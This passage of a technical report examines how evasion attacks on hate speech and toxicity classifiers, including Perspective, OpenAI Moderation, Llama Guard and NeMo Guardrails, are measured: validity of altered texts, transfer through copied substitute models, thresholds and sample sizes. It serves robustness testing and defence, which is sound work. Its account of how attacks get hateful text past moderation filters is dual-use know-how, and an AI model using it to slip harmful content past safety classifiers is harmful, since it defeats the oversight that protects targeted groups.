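The slope of this curve is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only about 0.001 at a score of 0.999. Suppose a text scores 0.999, so z is about 6.9, and one insult contributes 8 to z. Removing the insult lowers z to −1.1 and the score to 0.25, whereas an estimate from the slope would lower the score by only 8 × 0.001, to about 0.991.

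An attack that deletes a word and checks the score will detect the word's effect, but an attack that looks for a large gradient may miss it. If the computer rounds the score s to exactly 1, the calculated gradient can be zero for every word. An attacker with white-box access can avoid this problem by using z, the raw output from which s is calculated. A low success rate for an attack that uses s would therefore be weak evidence that the classifier is robust. Cleaning up the text before scoring it, for example by correcting its spelling, can also hide useful gradients.

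Even without this problem, gradients only roughly predict how an edit to text will affect a model's output, because replacing a word is a large change. In *Semantic Aggregated Adversarial Training Framework for Hate Speech Detection*, Zhang and colleagues tested several attacks on the same classifiers. HotFlip, which uses a model's gradients to decide which characters to change, fooled BERT-HateXplain, one of the open classifiers that Shen and colleagues evaluated, 25% to 52% of the time, depending on the dataset. TextBugger, which can work from scores alone, fooled it 51% to 87% of the time and did better than HotFlip on all eight datasets.

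Zhang and colleagues don't state what access each attack had, and the two attacks make different kinds of changes, so the gap in success rates doesn't show how much gradients help. A few figures also appear in more than one attack's table, which makes the exact rates less reliable. Still, anyone who tested BERT-HateXplain only with HotFlip would have thought it much more robust than it is. An operator with white-box access to a classifier should also run a direct attack that uses only the classifier's scores and a transfer attack from a substitute model, and treat the highest success rate as the minimum risk.

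Neither Shen and colleagues nor Becker and colleagues attacked TweetHate with its own gradients, although anyone can download the model. Their direct attack, which used only the model's scores, got 97.5% of the texts past it, so full knowledge of TweetHate could have raised that rate by at most 2.5 percentage points on the same texts.

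## Does an evasion count if the altered text is no longer hateful?

An altered text is a valid evasion only if the target classifier passes it and human readers still judge it hateful towards the same group. If the text has become harmless, the classifier is right to pass it, even if an attacker made it from a hateful one. Most published success rates, including nearly all of those given so far in this report, count every altered text that the target passes, whether or not it is still hateful.

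### How an alteration can remove the hate

Suppose the stand-in for a hateful sentence is again "All Plovians are dull." Changing it to "All Plovians are calm" removes the insult, and changing it to "All evenings are dull" removes the group, so a classifier is right to pass either sentence. If an attack instead replaces "Plovians" with the name of another group, the result is still hateful, and a classifier that passes it is wrong. But the attack isn't a valid evasion, because the original message didn't get through.

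Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024), in *TaeBench*, ran 25 attacks on three toxicity classifiers of their own and found many evasions in which the altered text was no longer toxic. One comment called a city's leaders incompetent, and the altered version called them capable. Some of these attacks pick replacement words that a language model rates as plausible in the same place, and an opposite is often as plausible as a synonym.

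Altered texts that are no longer hateful inflate transfer rates because any good classifier passes them. Suppose an attacker uses a substitute classifier to alter 100 hateful texts, and 25 of them lose their hateful meaning. An accurate target passes 23 of those 25, and also 24 of the 75 that are still hateful. The attack's success rate on this target is 47%, but only 24% of the texts are valid evasions. A cruder target that flags any text containing a swear word might pass only 10 of the 25 non-hateful texts. If it passes the same 24 hateful ones, the attack's success rate is 34%, and the cruder target looks more robust than the accurate one.

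Counting harmless texts as evasions inflates low evasion rates the most, in relative terms. Zhu and colleagues filtered their altered texts automatically and had people judge a sample of 200. About 5.8% of the filtered texts were not toxic. NeMo Guardrails, a moderation system that used GPT-3.5 here, passed 8.9% of the filtered texts made from Wikipedia comments. If it passed all the harmless ones, about two thirds of its apparent errors were correct decisions. The same correction would make little difference for Llama Guard, which passed 77.2%.

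Automatic filtering also discards valid evasions. The last step of the filter kept only texts that two language models both labelled toxic, which cut the collection from about 402,000 texts to 265,000. Judging by human ratings of samples from before and after this step, roughly three quarters of the discarded texts were still toxic and had therefore evaded at least one of the two models.

### What readers made of the texts in *HateBench*

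To check validity, Shen and colleagues randomly picked 30 hateful texts and manually examined the altered versions that each of their five direct attacks produced for each of the three targets, 450 in all. Three authors judged whether each altered text was still hateful and still aimed at the same identity group. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.788, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The table shows the share of altered texts that met both conditions.

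| Direct attack | Perspective | Moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 76.0% | 87.5% | 81.0% |
| TextBugger | 84.6% | 88.5% | 100.0% |
| PWWS | 71.4% | 83.3% | 76.9% |
| TextFooler | 73.3% | 92.6% | 85.7% |
| Paraphrase | 34.8% | 44.4% | 39.1% |

These percentages apparently cover only the altered texts that got past the target, because 76.0% is 19 out of 25 but isn't a whole number of texts out of 30. This is the right group to look at, since a text that the target still flags isn't an evasion.

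Excluding texts that are no longer equivalently hateful lowers the success rates of paraphrasing the most, from 82–94% to 29–42%. It also changes some other rankings. Against Perspective, PWWS had a higher raw success rate than TextBugger, but after the exclusion it falls slightly behind, with 67% to TextBugger's 72%.

### Leaving the names of groups alone

Shen and colleagues found that most of the invalid texts had stopped being hateful because the attack had replaced too many identity terms, which are among the words that affect the scores most. They therefore reran TextFooler, allowing it to change only words that don't refer to an identity group.

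Under this restriction, the attack got fewer texts past the targets, but nearly all of those texts stayed hateful towards the same group: 95.4% for Perspective, 96.2% for Moderation and 100% for TweetHate. To compare the two versions, multiply the success rate by the share of successes that are still equivalently hateful:

valid evasion rate = success rate × equivalence rate.

For Perspective, this gives 0.966 × 0.733 ≈ 0.71 for the unrestricted attack and 0.852 × 0.954 ≈ 0.81 for the restricted one, so the restricted attack produces more valid evasions despite its lower success rate. The table gives the corresponding products for the other targets and for the reproduction by Becker and colleagues, who used OpenAI's newer moderation model.

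| Target | Original study, unrestricted | Original study, restricted | Reproduction, unrestricted | Reproduction, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 71% | 81% | 77% | 86% |
| Moderation | 90% | 92% | 69% | 83% |
| TweetHate | 84% | 95% | 88% | 83% |

The ranking reverses for all three targets in the original study and for two of the three in the reproduction. The underlying rates are imprecise. If 73.3% means 22 of 30 texts, the true share could be anywhere from 56% to 86%, which puts the valid evasion rate for the unrestricted attack on Perspective between 54% and 83%. Multiplying the two rates also assumes that the annotated texts are typical of all the texts that evaded the target.

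Another problem is that the original study's restricted success rates may come from only a few dozen texts. The other rates for Perspective fit a total of 119 texts, but no whole number out of 119 gives the restricted rate of 85.2%, while 23 out of 27 does. The restricted rates for Moderation (95.5%) and TweetHate (95.2%) don't fit the totals behind the other attacks either. In the reproduction, which used the original 120 texts, the restricted attack succeeded 85.7% of the time against Perspective, 82.5% against the newer Moderation model and 91.7% against TweetHate. It needed about a third more queries than the unrestricted attack.

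### Ten texts per condition

Becker and colleagues annotated only 10 altered texts for each combination of attack and target, so a single text changes the products in the table by 8 to 10 points. The exception for TweetHate is due to one text that no longer targeted the same group. The restricted attack wasn't supposed to change identity terms, but a list of such terms can easily miss one.

The annotations recorded separately whether each altered text was still hateful and whether it still targeted the same group. In total, excluding paraphrases and the restricted attack, 117 of 120 altered texts were still hateful, but only 100 still targeted the same group. Word and spelling changes therefore rarely stop a text from being hateful, but they more often change or obscure its target.

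The two studies' results differ for paraphrases. The reproduction found that 3 of 10 texts were valid for Perspective, 7 of 10 for Moderation and 8 of 10 for TweetHate, whereas the original study found well under half for each target. Both used the same paraphrasing model and instruction, so the gap probably comes from chance or stricter annotators.

Whether the altered texts are still hateful also affects the comparison between OpenAI's two models. TextFooler got 99.1% of the texts past the newer model and 97.4% past the older one, but this may not mean the newer model is worse. Only 7 of the 10 annotated texts still targeted the same group, and Becker and colleagues consider the newer model "plausibly correct" not to flag texts that no longer do. When the attack could not change identity terms, its success rate against the newer model was 13 points lower than the rate reported for the older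 one.

### Why similarity scores can't replace readers

Human annotation is slow, so most studies report an automatic similarity score instead. *HateBench* uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector. The score is high if the vectors for the original and altered texts point in nearly the same direction. Replacing one word in a 50-word text may hardly change the direction, even if that word named the targeted group.

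The *HateBench* results show how similarity scores can mislead. For all three targets, DeepWordBug, which misspells words, had a lower similarity score than PWWS, which replaces them (0.791 against 0.837 for Perspective), yet more of its texts stayed as hateful as the originals. Readers can still understand a misspelled word, even though the misspelling lowers the score. They also notice when a text names a different group, which may not lower it. In the reproduction, the restricted attack on Perspective scored lower than the unrestricted one (0.844 against 0.871), although readers accepted all ten of its texts and only eight from the unrestricted attack.

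Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) studied this problem with film and business reviews in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether changes made by TextFooler and a genetic algorithm preserved the meaning of the text, and set the threshold at 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm 2.70, although both attacks automatically check that replacement words are close in meaning. In one review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, but many readers would also consider the altered review negative.

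The wording of the question also matters. Earlier studies often asked people how similar two texts were. Morris and colleagues recommend asking whether the meaning was preserved, because two sentences with different meanings can seem similar if they differ by only a few words.

TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% when researchers raised the minimum similarity for both the swapped words and the whole sentence and added a grammar checker. This figure shouldn't be applied to hate speech, where an evasion can be valid without keeping the whole meaning. Replacing one insult with another changes what a text says about a group but leaves it hateful, and bad grammar doesn't make it harmless. The restricted attack in *HateBench* left the targeted group unchanged and still got most texts past detection.

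People can also find valid alterations by hand. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), participants replaced words without changing the meaning and produced a substantial number of texts that fooled a classifier. Their texts were no more natural than those of the best algorithms and preserved the sentiment no better, but people needed far fewer computations to find them.

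A language model that reads both versions might do better than a similarity score, but it also makes errors. Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as a judge, and it called 18% of the harmless texts in the original collection hateful (748 of 4,197) and 7% of the hateful texts harmless (270 of 3,641). A judge that mistakes harmless texts for hateful ones would accept some altered texts as valid evasions even though they are no longer hateful.

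### Whose definition of hate applies?

Whether an altered text is still hateful depends on the definition of hate speech, and the target classifier may use a different definition from the annotators. The annotators in *HateBench* followed the United Nations' definition, which ends with an open category for any "other identity factor". OpenAI's definition, as Shen and colleagues quote it, covers only race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status and caste. The collection also contains texts about refugees and undocumented people, whose legal status isn't on that list. Suppose a text attacks refugees both for their nationality and for being refugees, and an alteration removes only the part about nationality. The annotators would still call the text hateful, so it would count as a valid evasion if the target passes it, but under OpenAI's definition, passing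 it might be correct.

The mismatch can be much larger in studies of toxicity. The annotators for *TaeBench* counted sexually explicit material and propaganda as toxic, along with hate speech and threats. If Llama Guard, like its successor in the test by Furniturewala and Zubiaga, does not flag comments that are merely rude, many of the altered comments behind its 77.2% would have passed without alteration.

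To tell whether a classifier made a mistake, an operator should therefore judge the altered texts by the policy the classifier is meant to enforce. Comparing several classifiers requires a single definition of hate speech, so some of the evasions counted will be differences in policy rather than mistakes.

### Texts prepared on a substitute

The annotations of altered hate speech in *HateBench* and its reproduction cover only direct attacks. Nobody has checked how many of the texts altered using a substitute model are still hateful, so the transfer rates can't be corrected in the same way.

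There is reason to expect more invalid texts among those made through a copy, because TextFooler replaces more words in them than it does in direct attacks. With the RoBERTa copy of Perspective, it replaces nine or ten words in a 50-word text instead of six. Each additional replacement may remove the insult or the reference to the group. These texts also have lower similarity scores, but for the reasons above, the scores can't show whether more of the texts are invalid.

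Texts that are no longer hateful probably make up a larger share of the successes in transfer attacks than in direct ones. A direct attack with TextFooler gets almost every altered text past the target, whether or not the text kept its meaning. Far fewer of the texts prepared on a substitute classifier get past, and those that are no longer hateful are more likely to succeed. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), a comparison of attacks on sentiment classifiers, reports results that fit this explanation. TextFooler was generally the best method at preserving a text's content, but its examples transferred worst, while a method whose examples transferred better did poorly on content. With all the methods tested, fooling the classifier meant losing some of the original sentiment.

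If the transferred texts were valid as often as the directly attacked ones, the 47.1% for the RoBERTa copy of Perspective would fall to about 35% (0.471 × 0.733). If only half were valid, it would fall to about 24%. Neither team reports running the restricted attack through a substitute, a test that would show how much transfer remains when group names are left unchanged.

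## How can transfer be measured fairly across models?

In a fair comparison, researchers count only texts that the target correctly flagged before the attack, test every target on the same texts under the same limits, and state the denominator of each percentage. Researchers don't agree on these choices. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), which sets out good practice for model stealing experiments, notes that studies differ in how they craft adversarial examples and which samples they alter.

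### Several rates from one run

Suppose a substitute catches 150 hateful texts. The target catches 130 of them and misses the other 20, so only the 130 are eligible. An attack uses the substitute to alter all 150 texts. It fools the substitute on 117 of the 130 eligible texts, and the target misses 47 of those 117. The target also misses 2 of the 13 eligible texts that the substitute still catches, and it still misses the original 20. Changing the same number of words at random in each eligible text instead makes the target miss 9 of the 130.

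Of the n = 130 eligible texts, a = 117 fool the substitute, b = 47 fool both models and c = 49 fool the target. The target missed m = 20 texts from the start, and random edits get r = 9 of the eligible texts past it.

| Rate | Formula | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source success rate | a / n | 117/130 = 90.0% | Does the attack work on the substitute? |
| Conditional transfer rate | b / a | 47/117 = 40.2% | If an alteration fools the substitute, how likely is it to fool the target? |
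| Joint rate | b / n | 47/130 = 36.2% | How many of the eligible texts fool both models? |
| Target success rate | c / n | 49/130 = 37.7% | How many of the eligible texts get past the target? |
| Count with earlier misses | (c + m) / (n + m) | 69/150 = 46.0% | How many texts does the target miss in the end, for whatever reason? |
| Excess over random edits | (c − r) / n | 40/130 = 30.8 points | How much of the success depends on the substitute's guidance? |

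An operator usually wants the target success rate. The 46.0% counts all 69 texts that the classifier missed, including 20 that it would have missed without any attack.

The conditional transfer rate is better for studying how far two models share weaknesses. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines it as a conditional probability, which for hateful texts is

P( f_t(x') = 0 | f_s(x) = f_t(x) = 1 and f_s(x') = 0 ).

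It prefers this to a joint probability, which also depends on the accuracy of both models and on how well the attack works on the source. In the invented run, the joint rate is the source success rate times the conditional transfer rate, 0.900 × 0.402 = 0.362. If the attack fooled the source half as often, the joint rate would halve, even if the two models still shared their weaknesses to the same degree.

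The conditional rate can still mislead anyone who uses it to rank attacks by danger. Suppose an attack fools the substitute on only the 30 easiest texts, and 18 of those also fool the target. Its conditional transfer rate is 60%, well above 40.2%, but it gets only about 14% of the eligible texts past the target.

Counting inputs that the target already misclassified can make different attacks look equally good. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares more than a hundred image attacks. It defines the success rate as the share of altered images that the target gets wrong, including those whose originals it also got wrong. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, a simple attack, I-FGSM, fooled VGG-16 36.5% of the time, and an improved version, EMI-FGSM, fooled it 84.7% of the time. Against a model hardened by training on adversarial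 examples, the same two attacks scored 39.7% and 43.6%. The hardened model shouldn't be easier to fool than VGG-16 with the weaker attack, so most of that 39.7% is probably images that it gets wrong even without the attack.

Another way to remove earlier misses is to subtract the target's accuracy on the altered texts from its accuracy on the originals, as *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2024) does with 245 altered texts from each of two datasets. In the invented run, accuracy falls from 130/150 to 81/150, a drop of 32.7 points. But changes in opposite directions cancel out. If the alterations also made the target catch 5 of the 20 texts it had originally missed, the drop would shrink to 29.3 points, even though the target would still miss the same 49 texts it had caught before alteration.

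Some targets are easier to fool than others, whatever the attack. To adjust for this, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the transfer success rate by the success rate of a white-box attack on the same target. Nobody outside Google can run a white-box attack on Perspective, but the direct attack's success rate can replace the white-box rate. For the RoBERTa copies in *HateBench*, the ratio is 49% for Perspective (47.1/96.6), 51% for TweetHate and 34% for Moderation. These ratios are close to the unadjusted rates because the direct attack almost always succeeded.

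The ratio of transfer success to direct attack success becomes unreliable when the direct attack is weak. Suppose two targets each miss 30% of the transferred texts, and the direct attack succeeds 90% of the time on one and 40% on the other. The ratios are 33% and 75%, although both targets miss the same share of transferred texts. A study that publishes the ratio should also publish the two rates used to calculate it.

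### Random edits as a control

Image researchers have two ways to check that an attack didn't succeed just by degrading the image. Wang, Zheng and colleagues limit the change in each pixel to 4 steps out of 255, because at the usual limit of 16 an attack can lower the accuracy of many models that share no particular weakness. They also run targeted attacks, which succeed only if the model gives one specific wrong label, and general damage to the image rarely causes that.

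For text, the limit becomes a cap on the share of words changed. The targeted attack does not carry over, because a hate speech classifier has only two labels, so any error on a hateful text produces the label the attacker wants. The main control is therefore random edits that take replacements from the attack's synonym list. One set of random edits may replace the insult by chance, so it is better to run several sets per text and average the results.

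Random edits are a weak baseline for a transfer attack because they mostly change unimportant words. A stricter control uses a fixed list to replace insults and group names, without using any model. If it fools the target classifier as often as the attack does, the substitute model has contributed nothing, and limiting queries to prevent model extraction wouldn't stop this kind of evasion.

The control texts also need the same conversion as the attacked ones. The attack Furniturewala and Zubiaga used lower-cases texts, and one of their examples changes "USA" to "us". A target that distinguishes capitals may treat "us" as the pronoun. One can measure this effect by converting the originals in the same way, without replacing any words, and counting how many the target then misses.

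Wang, Ge and colleagues describe a similar problem with images. Several studies test altered images as unrounded numbers, which an ordinary image file can't store, so Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend saving each image to a file before testing it. For text, the researcher should save the final string and submit that exact string to every target.

### Keeping only the texts that worked

Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked 7,400 texts for each of four classifiers, kept the altered texts from successful attacks, and measured each classifier's accuracy on them.

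| Classifier | Attack success on all 7,400 texts | Accuracy on the texts they kept |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on Jigsaw | 67.9% | 0.06% |
| RoBERTa, trained on Jigsaw | 32.6% | 0.21% |
| BERT, trained on ToxiGen | 69.1% | 0.20% |
| RoBERTa, trained on ToxiGen | 60.8% | 0.09% |

They conclude from the last column that even the strongest classifiers are entirely vulnerable. But any classifier's accuracy will be close to zero on texts kept because they fooled it, however rarely the attack works. The RoBERTa classifier trained on Jigsaw withstood the attack on about two thirds of the texts. Since it classified at least 93% of ordinary Jigsaw comments correctly, its accuracy over all the attacked texts was probably around 60%.

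Testing only on texts that fooled the classifier also makes defences look better than they are. Furniturewala and Zubiaga switched off one attention head, an internal component of that classifier, and its accuracy on the kept texts rose by 70.4 points. Those texts were chosen because they fooled that exact version of the classifier, so almost any change to it would correct some of its answers. Retraining the classifier from a different random start would show how much accuracy returns without a defence.

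A modified classifier also needs to be tested with a new attack. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns against testing a defended model only on examples made for the undefended one, since the defence may have moved the weaknesses without removing them. The paper re-examines PixelDefend, which cleans up images before classifying them. The original evaluation found 75% accuracy under attack, but stronger attacks reduced it to below 10%.

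If a researcher sends the target only the texts that fooled the substitute, readers can calculate the conditional rate but not the target success rate. In the invented run, sending only those 117 texts would miss the 2 that fool the target but not the substitute. Sending all the altered texts would take 13 more queries.

### Attack texts in the training data

A substitute trained on the target's output for a text may behave unusually when someone attacks that same text. Its decision boundary might be more accurate near that text, which would help transfer. It might instead become so confident that the attack has to change more words, which could also help transfer but do more damage to the meaning.

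About 96 of the 120 texts attacked in *HateBench* would have been in each copy's training data, and neither Shen and colleagues nor Becker and colleagues mention removing them. Anyone with the saved split could compare the rate on these texts with the rate on the other 24 or so, although a rate measured on 24 texts can easily be off by 20 percentage points.

It is safer to set the attack texts aside before collecting any of the target model's outputs. If a dataset comes with a test set, *I Stolenly Swear* recommends leaving that set intact, because using part of it for the attack and testing on the rest can distort the results.

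Holding out individual texts isn't enough if the collection contains near-copies. Becker and colleagues gave each language model six prompts about each of 34 identity groups and ran every prompt three times, so a held-out text can closely resemble texts in the training data. Holding out whole combinations of prompt and group, of which there are 204, avoids this. For posts written by people, the equivalent is to keep reposts and replies that quote each other on the same side of the split.

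The attack texts should also be the same for every target. If each target is tested on whatever it catches, a classifier that catches only blatant hate is tested only on blatant hate, which may be harder to disguise. Wang, Zheng and colleagues use only inputs that every compared system classifies correctly before the attack. But one weak target then removes many subtle texts from every target's test, so the results should include how many texts each target missed before the attack.

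### Texts selected at one threshold and judged at another

*HateBench* selected 120 texts for OpenAI's older Moderation model at a threshold of 0.055 but judged them at 0.37, so six passed as non-hateful without being altered. The published rate for the BERT copy, 25.4% (29/114), seems to exclude those six. Counting them as successes would raise it to 29.2% (35/120). The other 114 texts would have qualified at either threshold, so the mismatch affected this rate less than one might expect.

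Becker and colleagues name the threshold mismatch as a likely cause of the 6.2-point drop in the success rate of direct attacks on their fresh sample, which they drew with consistent thresholds. The drop is averaged over 12 success rates. They report it as the average for Moderation and TweetHate, but in their tables only Perspective and TweetHate, whose thresholds had matched all along, give that average. Success rates fell by an average of 7.8 points for Perspective, 4.6 for TweetHate and only 1.9 for Moderation.

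The six borderline texts may also have been easy to push past the other two targets. But direct attacks already got about 80% of the fresh texts through, so replacing 5% of a sample with texts that always succeed would raise the success rate by only about one point.

The original sample also underrepresented jailbroken models (models tricked into ignoring their safety rules), which produced 83% of its texts but 95% of all qualifying texts. A random draw of 120 texts would almost never differ that much. Still, even if every text from an ordinary prompt had evaded detection, the imbalance would account for only two or three points.

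Chance could explain much of the rest. A single attack's success rate will often differ by five percentage points between two random samples of 120 texts. Becker and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0012 for the drop, from a test that treats the 12 success rates as independent. But all 12 come from the same two sets of texts, and a set with easier texts raises many of the rates together. The p-value therefore makes the drop look more certain than it is.

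### Thresholds matched on false alarms

Using one threshold consistently makes a target's own rate meaningful, but one target can still be stricter than another. The precision and recall that Becker and colleagues list for the original detector comparison imply that Perspective flagged about 22% of the harmless texts in the collection and TweetHate flagged about 8.5%. If the attacks used the same thresholds, Perspective had an advantage, because a classifier that flags more harmless texts will usually also flag more altered ones.

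To remove this advantage, the researcher runs all the targets on one set of harmless texts and gives each target the lowest threshold at which it flags no more than a chosen share α of them:

τ_t = the smallest τ for which (number of harmless texts with s_t(x) > τ) / (number of harmless texts) ≤ α.

With α = 5%, it takes about 1,800 harmless texts to measure the false alarm rate to within one percentage point. If a service returns only labels, the researcher can't adjust its threshold but can measure its false alarm rate and set the other targets' thresholds to match.

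Matching would probably change the results more for Perspective than for TweetHate. Becker and colleagues plotted each detector's performance at different thresholds. TweetHate's performance hardly changed over a wide range, while Perspective's dropped on both sides of a peak because more of its scores lie in the middle.

The harmless texts should include friendly and neutral statements about the groups that hate speech targets. When Becker and colleagues chose thresholds for the best overall performance, nearly all the detectors wrongly flagged many harmless texts about gay people. This did not happen with the original study's results. A false alarm rate that looks acceptable on average can be very high for one group.

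Changing the threshold also changes which texts are eligible, so the target success rate can rise or fall. Readers can see this effect if a study reports the number of eligible texts and the share of all hateful texts missed before and after the attack.

### Equal budgets

Two attacks are comparable only if they are allowed to change the same share of the text. In *HateBench*, the attacks that used copies of the target model changed different shares of the words, because each stopped once it had fooled its own copy. Capping every attack at the same share of words gives them equal limits, and testing several caps, such as 5%, 10% and 20%, shows how quickly success rates against the target rise as more changes are allowed. An attack that stops early may not use its full allowance, so the test should also include a version that continues to the cap.

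A fair comparison should also limit the number of queries to the target classifier, counting both those used to train the substitute model and the final submissions, including any retries.

Published rates from different studies rarely share such limits. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) avoids this problem for images by running more than 30 attacks in one framework. Wang, Ge and colleagues say studies should report how much computation each attack uses, since many recent image attacks do better by calculating gradients for many copies of each image. They also recommend comparing attacks only with others of the same kind. That makes sense for ranking new methods, but an operator wants to know which attack of any kind gets the most texts past the classifier.

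### Several substitutes and several copies

The result of a transfer test with one substitute model may depend more on that substitute than on the target. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, found that image researchers had mostly tested transfer between convolutional networks, which share some of their biases, and had often overestimated it. Transfer was extremely low on a wider benchmark, and the ranking of the attacks changed.

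The more successful of two attacks on one model can be the less successful on another. In results from Wang, Ge and colleagues, an attack called RAP, prepared on ResNet-50, fooled VGG-16 slightly more often than one called GRA did (87.8% against 84.6%). ResNet-50 and VGG-16 are both convolutional. Against ViT, which isn't, GRA succeeded almost twice as often as RAP (46.3% against 23.8%).

The same can happen with text if every model in a test belongs to the BERT family. A test can avoid this by including substitutes that split words differently and, if the operator knows the target's base model, at least one that shares it. The choice of substitute matters for TweetHate, whose transfer rate more than doubles when a RoBERTa copy replaces a BERT copy.

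Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that nobody can test every possible substitute and propose choosing some that are similar to the target and some that are dissimilar. They recommend using more than two substitutes, preferably at least five. They measure similarity with centred kernel alignment, which compares two networks' patterns of internal activity on the same inputs and gives a score from 0 to 1. They suggest treating image networks above about 0.55 as similar and those below about 0.35 as dissimilar. These cut-offs reflect the range found among convolutional image networks, so there is no reason to expect them to fit text classifiers. The calculation also needs access to the target's internals, which an operator has but an outside researcher usually doesn't.

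A substitute with the same architecture as the target isn't enough if the target has a defence. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found weak transfer between image models with the same architecture when only one of them had been hardened. Images prepared on a system with one purifier (a step that cleans the image before classification) fooled systems with other purifiers 80.4% of the time on average. All of these systems used the same classifier after the purifier, which probably made transfer easier. Still, if a target corrects spelling before scoring, at least one of the substitutes used to attack it should do so too.

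Each substitute also needs several training runs from different random starts. The RoBERTa copy of TweetHate differed by ten points between two studies on the same texts, and it's impossible to tell from a single copy whether such a difference is typical. Extra runs add no training queries. Five types of substitute, with three runs of each and 380 texts, produce 5,700 final submissions per target, which take about 95 minutes at one request per second.

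### The full matrix of sources and targets

The results belong in a matrix with one row for each source model and one column for each target model. Yuan and colleagues published such a matrix for their 63 text classifiers, which form 3,906 source-target pairs of different models. A matrix lets readers check whether a high average comes from a few pairs of closely related models.

*HateBench* used each copy only against the model it was copied from. Testing the copy of Perspective against TweetHate, and the copy of TweetHate against Perspective, would show how much an attacker gains by copying the right target. Testing a substitute with the same architecture but trained on public labels would show whether copying helps at all. If that substitute did as well as the copies, an operator would gain little from detecting attempts to copy its model.

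*The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* (2023) reduces a matrix of transfer rates to two numbers per model. "Transmissibility" measures how well examples made on the model fool others, and "receivability" measures how well examples made on others fool it. Receivability is the square root of the sum of the squared rates in the model's column, so large rates count for more than they would in an average. It also grows with every source added, so it is comparable only between targets that faced the same number of sources.

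The way results are summarized can change which model ranks as more exposed. In the original *HateBench* results, the target success rate averaged over the BERT and RoBERTa copies is 42.5% for Perspective and 35.2% for TweetHate. The receivability formula also ranks Perspective first. But if attackers can choose the better copy, TweetHate is slightly more exposed, with a rate of 49.6% compared with 47.1% for Perspective.

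The highest rate is usually the most relevant to an operator, but it tends to be too high because it is partly due to luck. If five substitutes each had a true success rate of 38%, and each was tested on a separate set of 130 texts, the highest measured rate would average about 43%. To avoid this, the researcher can use half the texts to find the best substitute and the other half to measure its success rate.

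If an attacker can submit versions of a text made with several substitutes, the relevant figure is the share of texts for which at least one version evades the target classifier. This share has to be counted directly, not estimated from each substitute's separate success rate, because the substitutes tend to fail on the same texts.

### How many texts the test needs

For a measured rate p and n texts, the 95% interval extends about

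1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

on either side. In the invented run, 37.7% of 130 texts gives a margin of 8.3 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 46%. A margin of 5 points takes about 380 eligible texts. If the target catches 87% of what the substitute catches, as in the invented run, the researcher needs to start with about 440 texts that the substitute catches.

Detecting a difference between transfer rates of 40% and 45% four times out of five would take about 1,500 texts per target if each target gets its own set. Giving both targets the same texts usually reduces this number, because the test can then be based only on the texts where their results differ.

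Suppose two targets face the same 380 altered texts. Target A misses 152 (40.0%) and target B misses 125 (32.9%). Both miss 100, so 52 texts get past only A and 25 get past only B. If the targets were equally vulnerable, those 77 texts should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 52 to 25 would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. This paired comparison is called McNemar's test, and it works equally well for two attacks on one target. A test that ignored the pairing and compared only 40.0% with 32.9% would give a probability of about 4%.

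Reusing the same texts doesn't increase the sample size. Running 380 texts through 15 classifier copies produces 5,700 results, but they still come from only 380 texts and 15 copies. To get a confidence interval that accounts for this, the researcher can repeatedly draw texts and copies at random with replacement, keeping all the results for each text together, and see how much the average rate varies.

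### Human checks and dated versions

Human readers have to check the altered texts that get past the target. If they accept 36 of the 49 in the invented run, the valid evasion rate is 36/130, or 27.7%. The 9 texts that got through after random edits need the same check. If 8 of them are valid, the excess over random edits falls from 30.8 points to 21.5 (28/130).

A large matrix of model pairs produces too many successful adversarial examples for people to read, so they can check a random sample of 50 from each pair. If three quarters of a pair's successes are valid, the sample estimates that share to within about 12 percentage points. The readers shouldn't know which model or attack a text came from. Mixing in unaltered hateful texts and harmless ones with known labels shows how often the readers make mistakes.

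Studies should also report the exact version of each model and the date of the test. Becker and colleagues used a dated version of OpenAI's newer model, which others can request for as long as OpenAI offers it. Downloaded models change too. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend loading ResNet models with the setting "DEFAULT" to get the updated and more robust parameters. But a later update could change what that setting loads, so a study should record the version or keep a copy of the file.

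Some services, including Perspective, can change without giving users access to the old version. To detect changes, researchers can submit a fixed set of unaltered texts at the start and end of each run and save the scores. If the scores differ, the model or its settings changed during the run, and results from before and after the change don't belong in the same comparison.
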